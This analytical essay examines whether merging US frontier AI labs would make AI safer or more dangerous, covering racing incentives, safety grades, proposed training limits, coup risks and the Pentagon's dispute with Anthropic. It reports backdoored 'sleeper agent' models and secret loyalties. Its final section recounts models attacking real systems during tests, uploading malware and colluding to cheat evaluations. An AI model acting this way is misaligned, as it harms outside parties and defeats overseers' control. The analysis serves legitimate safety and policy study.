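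After a merger, labs could no longer use US rivals as this excuse, but they could still use foreign ones, because OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, including a Chinese one.

### Slowing down alone

In September 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that they wanted others to slow down with them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others did, but said that limiting the pace of progress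 would require the whole industry to take part.

Many of their employees agreed. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, chose to leave instead, and wrote that neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

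The people making these statements have a stake in the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and a general slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that really can't be careful unless its rivals are should welcome a rule that requires them all to be careful.

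Both companies have also slowed down on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Altman and Brockman later wrote that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*.

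Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to embarrassment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks without a particular incident prompting it. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related work.

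Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Gan's illustrative numbers suggest a smaller disadvantage. If three labs are level and one falls six weeks behind, its chance of winning the commercial prize drops from 33% to about 31%. If it falls a year behind, its chance drops to 17%. So labs can slow down alone for a matter of weeks, but it is quite plausible that they can't for a year or more, the kind of delay that makes a large difference to safety in Gan's model.

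### Competing on safety

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how a race to the top is supposed to work. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it follows. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure.

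He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade-off because Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards a safety standard he considers far too low. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices mainly to fit in there, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts recruits.

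The spread of safety frameworks fits Amodei's account. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025. But governments were also pushing labs to adopt them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute links recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe. The retreat from pledges to pause also spread among these companies, so labs seem to copy each other's exemptions as readily as their safeguards.

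Rivals can also examine each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but also made up more answers. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied too readily with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons, but that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models.

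This work was useful, and an ordinary outside auditor would have struggled to match the testers' experience. But it was voluntary, and the models were already on sale, so the results came too late to stop a release. Commercial rivalry also interfered at about the same time, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking the terms of service but said safety testing could continue.

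Uninvited criticism from competitors can have some effect. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained in public, and xAI published a report the next month. A year later it apparently released Grok 4.5 without a safety report, so the criticism doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect.

Competition limits what labs will make public. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against that evidence. A merged lab would no longer need to hide such evidence from other American labs, but it would still want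 to hide it from foreign ones and might publish less.

Cooperation has continued regardless. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. In 2026 the labs began to publish internal measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about secrecy, such figures could help labs slow down together.

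### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for slower AI development, grades companies on safety twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted this into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The American companies did as follows, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0:

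| | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |

Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. All five companies scored lower on it than on sharing information. One would expect this if labs compete on the kinds of safety that recruits and customers can see. The gap could also mean that controlling such AI is harder than publishing documents, in which case a monopolist might also have received a D.

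The weaker labs are not all catching up, so competition does not seem to be improving safety at every lab. Since the winter edition, Meta has risen from D to D+, but xAI has fallen from D to F and OpenAI from C+ to C. Some of xAI's fall may be because it didn't answer the survey this time. The ranking fits the Oxford model's prediction that weaker teams take fewer precautions, though with five companies it could easily have other causes, such as who founded them. Mistral, the only European company in the index, came last of the nine, so having few rivals at home is not enough to make a lab careful.

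The institute acknowledges that it based its grades mostly on what companies disclose and couldn't verify their claims. For instance, it couldn't assess how well they protect their model weights. A lab with excellent practices would therefore get a poor grade if it kept them secret.

If the grades are taken at face value, though, a single project that adopted the average practice of the five companies would score about 1.8, roughly a C-. That would be better than Meta and xAI but worse than the other three. If any one careless lab could cause a catastrophe (a weakest-link risk), the improvement on Meta and xAI might outweigh the decline from the other three. But if most of the danger comes from whoever has the most capable model, the merger would make things worse, because the labs with the strongest models in late 2026 also had the better grades.

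A merged lab's safety standards would depend largely on who ran it and whether anyone else could stop them, so there is no particular reason to expect the average of the original labs' standards. Under the deal OpenAI's directors discussed in 2023, Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI, which would probably have raised standards there. A government might choose different leaders, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that it wouldn't necessarily favour the lab with the firmest limits.

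The power to stop a release is also weaker than it should be in the labs that would merge. The index's reviewers want OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its safety advisers, and they couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Managers looking for savings might also treat three safety teams running similar tests as duplication, even though the second and third teams are valuable because they catch what the first one missed.

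A common rule can bring the worst labs up to a minimum safety standard without lowering the standards of the best ones. This is an advantage over a single project, which has only one standard, whether good or bad.

### Proposals for a shared limit

By late 2026 the labs' leaders were proposing such rules themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing one on how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Models read text in small pieces called tokens. A model's loss is its average surprise at each next token, and perplexity expresses the same uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens to choose between. OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of 2.7. Its models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

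Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, set using loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November follows the same general idea, requiring safeguards before each step up.

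Such a limit could apply quite soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

Twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, around 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A limit on loss alone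 would therefore push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. He also considers loss easy to game.

The two companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each measures loss on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that even a shared test wouldn't entirely fix this, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard to predict, with 90 units of surprise in total. If the first reads it as 100 tokens and the second as 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. The second model would reach a fixed limit first without being any better.

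An outside evaluator could solve that problem fairly simply by keeping a secret set of texts, testing every lab's models on it and measuring surprise per character instead of per token. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is more serious, because it means a limit on loss can't work without a limit on what labs do afterwards. A single project would also need a stopping rule of this kind, but it would have no competitor with the data and motive to find the rule's flaws.

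The labs differ most over enforcement. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier. Amodei wants Congress to require government-approved testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Given how these companies have treated their earlier promises to pause, a limit that each lab measures and enforces itself would probably last only until one believed another was about to break it.

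## Threat analysis: power with one developer or several

A government that ran the only American lab need not worry about a competitor breaking a shared limit. It would also control AI that no other American organisation could match. Researchers study how a person or small group could use that position to take power, and whether a merger would make each step easier. They can show that a route exists, but not how likely anyone is to take it, because nobody has yet used AI to seize a country.

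### Forethought's case against a single project

The fullest treatment of the question is a note that Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote for Forethought in December 2024 and revised in March 2025. They think it is very unclear whether a single Western project would be good or bad. Their best guess, which they hold tentatively, is that it would be worse than several because it would concentrate power, and they call the note rough. They say more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

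Their guess is that a single project would concentrate power to an extreme degree and bring little benefit in return. They think China would respond by speeding up, regulation could deal with much of the domestic race, and the government could help several labs protect their models well enough. A reader could agree about power and still favour a merger because its benefits seem larger.

A merger would concentrate power partly by removing expert critics. Rival labs have the skill to recognise malpractice at another lab and a commercial reason to expose it. They can also compete to reassure customers that their AI serves the public and not just its developer.

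Rivals may be less useful for catching hidden abuse than Forethought expects, because they see little of each other's models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A competitor normally has only customer access, and it can't use an unreleased model at all. Four teams is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that catching well-hidden abuse takes inside access, which a government could also grant to inspectors of a single project. Rival labs would still help by employing people outside the project who were qualified to inspect it.

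A merger would also weaken the pressure to sell the best models widely. This affects power as well as prices, because courts, newspapers, state governments and opposition parties could use AI nearly as capable as the project's to check what it was doing or defend themselves against it. Forethought worries that people outside the project would lose access to abilities far beyond those of a better chatbot. The project would often have a good reason to withhold a dangerous model, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether its managers were being careful or keeping an advantage for themselves.

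Finally, a single project would work more closely with the executive branch. Forethought expects any AGI project to have close ties to the government, but the president has limited attention, so fewer projects should mean closer ties to each. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to restrain each other.

Separate labs can still work closely with the state, though. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records that show close relationships between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But separate companies keep the ability to have a serious dispute with the government and stay in business.

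### AI-enabled coups and secret loyalties

People who try to seize power have always needed many others to help them. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but many of the soldiers held back and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to systems that far surpass people at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use them to build up power until they could take over.

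A merger would help insiders most with the last of these. With three labs a few months apart, conspirators at one lab would face opponents with AI nearly as good as theirs. In a single project, they would have no such opponents and no competitor pushing them to sell their best systems. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability, and insiders at the leading lab would then have much the same opportunity without a merger.

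The number of labs matters less if the danger is a president with an obedient robot army. The president could buy the robots from five companies as easily as from one, unless the companies refused to sell them or trained their systems to reject illegal orders. A law on whose orders military AI may follow would probably do more good than adding another supplier.

To create a secret loyalty, an insider would train a model to behave normally until a trigger caused it to act. Hubinger and colleagues built a crude example in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against examples of it could teach the model to hide it better. A real secret loyalty would be much harder to create, because the model would have to recognise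 its opportunity and pursue a complicated aim. However, a loyal model that helped to train its successors might pass the loyalty on to them.

Forethought thinks a single project could probably install a secret loyalty undetected more easily than one of several labs could. Five labs have more leaders who might try, but a loyalty planted at one of them would affect only that lab's systems. A loyalty planted in a single project could reach every agency and army unit that used American AI.

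Suppose each supplier's AI has an independent 5% chance of carrying a secret loyalty. If the government uses three suppliers instead of one, and a coup would need at least two of their AIs, the chance that enough are compromised falls from 5% to 0.7%. If one compromised AI is enough, the chance rises to 14%. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, but this advice is sound only if the loyal systems could stop the disloyal one. It would help not to give any one supplier's AI control of a whole military function.

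### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best real test so far of whether having several suppliers restrains a government, although it was about contract terms and not a coup. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

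On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He set a three-day deadline and threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including non-military work. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

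The government's designations of Anthropic rested on two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, though nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. The judge also noted that the government had treated Anthropic as essential to national security when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but as a danger when it designated the company.

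The second case had the opposite result. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law passed in 2018, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September. The majority held that a supplier able to manipulate how its product works can be a risk under that law even if its motives are good, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.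 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, including OpenAI's and xAI's. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that Sankar, technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, claimed the change had no effect on operations. Michael and Sankar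 both had reasons to present the switch as a success, but the Pentagon did replace a supplier it had relied on heavily, in about seven months.

Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon and brought the argument into the open, but did not stop it from finding suppliers whose terms it liked better. More suppliers make both results more likely. Suppose the government makes an improper demand and each lab has an independent 30% chance of refusing:

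| Number of labs | Chance that at least one refuses | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |

Having several labs helps get a warning to the public but does little to block the government. A single project could in principle block it, but 30% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that its managers would, since the government could dismiss them.

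Labs also learn from what happens to each other. In her dissent, as Bot Mutiny reports, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the Pentagon drops every supplier that objects, it could end up with three or four that all accept the same terms and so provide less of a check than their number suggests. Still, some in the industry backed Anthropic. Clearinghouse lists a supporting brief from OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, and another from several technology trade associations.

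Anthropic could refuse the government partly because it had other customers and could afford to sue. Hegseth's order to contractors threatened that independence, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that he had no legal authority for it. Several labs can therefore restrain a government only if the government can't ruin the ones that object.

A lab also has much less power after it has delivered a model. The same court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. Its real chances to object came when it negotiated the contract and when it trained the next model.

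The Pentagon's Michael told reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because its developer might have fallen behind the others (Vincent). Merging the American labs would make the Pentagon dependent on a single supplier again.

### Companies, voters and loss of control

A few companies already hold a great deal of power over AI, so a merger would not take control away from the general public. Forethought accepts that the extra concentration would matter less if power would end up in a few hands anyway. This could happen if one lab automated its research and pulled ahead of the rest. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring such a lab to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and possibly to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). These rules would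 limit the lab's advantage only while it has competitors capable of using the weights.

Those companies are also not accountable to voters. When Hegseth announced the ban, he said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Most people would probably agree with him about who should command the military, and Amodei had written much the same thing the day before. But a company that declines a contract has not taken command of anything, because the government can use another supplier, as it did.

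Elections are also a weak check on a secret project. Voters can't judge work they don't know about, and people who had used the project's AI to take power might never have to face another election. Congress could make private labs and the military more accountable by passing laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would work equally well with one supplier or several. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes protects people only as far as the law does, and Anthropic complained that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote surveillance law.

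The case for a merger is much stronger for someone who thinks people are likely to lose control of AI. If an AI takeover and a permanent dictatorship are equally bad, a merger is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a takeover by more than it increases the chance of a dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so a merger that halved it would gain less than five percentage points. In Gan's main case, merging three American labs that face one strong foreign rival gains 28 points, and anyone who believed that could reasonably accept a substantial risk of dictatorship. But the argument is weaker if regulators could enforce a common rule on separate labs, because then only the safety beyond what that rule provides would count in a merger's favor.

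Forethought points out that racing also raises the risk of a coup, because guarding against a coup takes time and money. A merger that slowed AI development would give inspectors longer to search for secret loyalties, but it would also create the organisation where missing a secret loyalty would do the most harm.

### Designs for a limited project

Forethought proposes that many companies adapt and sell a single project's models. This would also limit the project's power, because many others would have access to models nearly as good as its best. The project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. If the companies received the weights, their researchers could also examine the models' internals for hidden loyalties, as three of the four teams did in the auditing experiment.

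But every company would start from a model that the same people had trained. If one of those people had planted a loyalty in the model, every product built on it might inherit that loyalty, so competition among sellers would give less protection than competition among developers. The project would also be the only one with access to its best model until it chose to share it, and conspirators might need only a short time to act.

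The design has become less suitable since 2024 because reinforcement learning now accounts for a large part of what models can do. If private companies did this later training, they could race each other to make the shared model more capable, and the merger would have moved the race to a later stage of training. If the project did it, the companies would have less to compete over and the project would have more power. A government could also license the later training, but that is close to setting a common rule for separate labs, which might not need a merger.

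Forethought also suggests barring the project from activities that could bring it political influence, such as lobbying, advertising and investing in media companies. The project could be required to publish its capabilities and risk analyses. It could also face limits on how closely it works with the government, though these are hard to reconcile with a project that the government runs.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should. She developed seven features for such a project from interviews with experts. The most important for limiting power is a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block major decisions, including the training of new models. Others are internal auditors, a risk team separate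 from the people managing the risks, and rules for pausing. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case at formal checkpoints that it was safe to continue.

Under her reporting rules, technical teams would report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever effective compute grew by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a warning list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the intelligence alert system that the United States set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Researchers who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue for them anonymously, through a process that had to resolve the dispute and not merely record it.

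These rules would work well if the project's leaders were honest but badly informed. They would do less if the leaders were themselves the danger, because the reports go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk team. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for an internal power grab and to give whistleblowers stronger protection. Current law protects some disclosures only if they concern a "substantial and specific danger", and she would consider extending protection to people who reasonably believe that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. A whistleblower would still need someone outside the project with the power to act.

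### What would make the rules hold

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this. A president who wanted to misuse an AI project could try to replace its auditors and board, and recent dismissals of federal officials suggest that legal protections might not prevent this. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct in federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump's removal of members of two boards stand while those members challenged it, although Congress had meant the boards to be independent.

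The courts might intervene, but they are cautious in national security cases. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. According to Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war. Judges would presumably be at least as reluctant to halt a national AI project. Someone would also have to bring a case, and a project's employees would have less money and probably less legal standing than a company that had lost its contracts.

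Rules are harder to ignore when someone else controls a resource the project needs. Congress could fund the project for only a year at a time. Separate companies could own the data centres and refuse to start a large training run without the board's approval. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to explore chips with built-in controls, mainly to verify international agreements, and the same technology might let the board block an unapproved run in the US. None of these measures would stop a group that already had a model powerful enough to carry out a coup, so they would have to be in place before the project trained such a model.

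The best time to set the terms is therefore before the merger, while Congress and the labs can still refuse to go ahead. Congress did something like this for nuclear energy in 1946, when the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also set up a joint congressional committee and required the commission to keep it fully informed. The committee lasted for three decades and developed expertise, though critics came to see it as a promoter of nuclear power. An AI committee could likewise end up promoting the project it was supposed to oversee.

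Forethought notes that a single project and a system of several labs would each work well only if the government did its job well. A government able to restrain its own AI project could therefore probably regulate several private labs too. Regulating the labs would be easier, because officials would be enforcing limits on companies instead of on themselves and the president they work for.

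## Risk analysis: accidents and errors with one lab or several

The leaders of a single project could cause a disaster by mistake even if they had no wish to abuse their power. Opponents and supporters of a merger are each right about a different risk. Opponents say that one project would be a single point of failure, and supporters reply that more labs mean more chances of disaster.

### Weakest links and best shots

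In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. Flooding there is a weakest-link risk because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the least careful builder determines how safe everyone is. He contrasted this with several missile batteries defending a city against one incoming missile. Their defence is a best-shot benefit because the city survives if any battery hits the missile.

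An AI that permanently escaped human control would be a weakest-link risk, because it would harm everyone whichever lab built it. If three labs each independently had a 10% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Merging them would lower the risk as long as the merged lab's chance of causing one was below 27.1%, about 2.7 times that of each original lab.

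This argument for merging can hold even if the merged lab is managed quite badly. If two labs each have a 5% chance of disaster and a third has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 27.8%, so a merged lab only as careful as the worst of them would still reduce the risk. The argument is weaker if the danger comes with each powerful model rather than with each lab. A merged lab that trained as many such models as the three labs combined, with the same care, would face the same total risk.

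Suppose three separate labs control their models by the same method, the method has a critical flaw, and each lab has an independent 40% chance of finding it in time. The chance that at least one lab finds it in time is then 78.4%. A merged team would have more people than any of the three labs, but people who develop a method together tend to make the same assumptions about it. To match the separate labs' combined chance of finding the flaw, its managers might have to fund several groups that check the method independently.

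Breakdowns are also a reason to have several labs. If each of three labs has an independent 10% chance of being out of action when a hospital or an army needs it, all three will be out together 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single project. The Space Force relied on having another launch provider when it moved launches from the Vulcan rocket to SpaceX.

Whether one lab or three is safer depends partly on how likely their shared method is to have a fatal flaw. Suppose that an undetected flaw causes a disaster, that labs tell each other about any flaw they find, and that a merged lab is as careful and perceptive as one of the old labs. If the method has a 20% chance of being fatally flawed, the total risk is 30.2% with three labs and 20.8% with one. The merger stops reducing risk once that chance passes about 45%, or about 22% if the merged lab is twice as accident-prone as one of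 the old labs. So people who deeply distrust current alignment methods may have more reason to want several labs checking them, although they often favour a merger.

In practice, labs don't tell each other everything. If a lab that finds the flaw tells each rival only half the time, any given lab has a 61.6% chance of learning about it, not 78.4%. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One good lab is enough to find a flaw, but the fix has to reach every lab that uses the method, and the worst of them may fail to make it.

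### When labs fail together

These calculations assume that the labs fail independently, but they train similar models on similar data and often hire the same people. Suppose there is some chance that they share the weakness or blind spot that matters, so that all three fail or succeed together, and that otherwise they are independent:

| Chance that the labs share the weakness | At least one of three causes a disaster | At least one of three finds the flaw | All three are out of action |
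|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.1% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 18.6% | 59.2% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 11.7% | 43.8% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

In the bottom row, three labs are no more dangerous than one and no better at finding flaws, so a merger could improve safety only by making the remaining lab more careful. Gan's two versions of the hazard resemble the two extremes. In one version the total danger is the same regardless of the number of labs, and in the other it grows with each added lab.

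The more alike the labs are, the less a merger changes the risk of accidents, which weakens the arguments for and against merging by similar amounts. In the example with a 20% chance of a fatal flaw, the merger lowers the risk by 9.4 percentage points if the labs are independent, but by 4.4 points if they have a 50% chance of sharing their weaknesses. The point at which the merger stops helping falls only from 45% to 41%.

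### One faulty test at four labs

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. These incidents are the best evidence yet of how correlated the labs' failures are. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve hidden data. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the tests' isolation controls (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

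Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one mistake by one supplier largely explains why four labs each appeared to lose control of a model. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. There may have been more cases. Martin (2026) reported in August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the supplier would not say whether the flaw had affected its other clients.

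The models behaved differently once they were online. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in two others, but stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's model made unauthorised changes to another company's systems.

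Anthropic's models also differed from each other. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, but convinced itself that the internet was simulated and uploaded it. Fifteen real systems installed the software. An unreleased model stopped when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A merged lab could therefore keep some variety by training several different models.

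OpenAI's worst incident had a different cause. In July, during the company's own hacking tests, its agents used previously unknown software flaws to get onto the internet and attack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the tests, and that 700 of them joined the attack. In each of Anthropic's incidents, a single copy of Claude acted alone. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious as the incidents it already knew about. This suggests that labs using broadly similar methods can still fail separately.

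The Hugging Face attack also shows how a single point of failure can arise inside a lab. OpenAI had meant to keep most of the agents apart, but they could all reach the same internal software server, and they used it to combine their work and computing power. In a merged lab that ran everything on one network, such agents would have more work and computing power to combine.

One lab's failure can contribute to another's. In a separate exercise that July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave models internet access. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan. OpenAI (2026) explained that in one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

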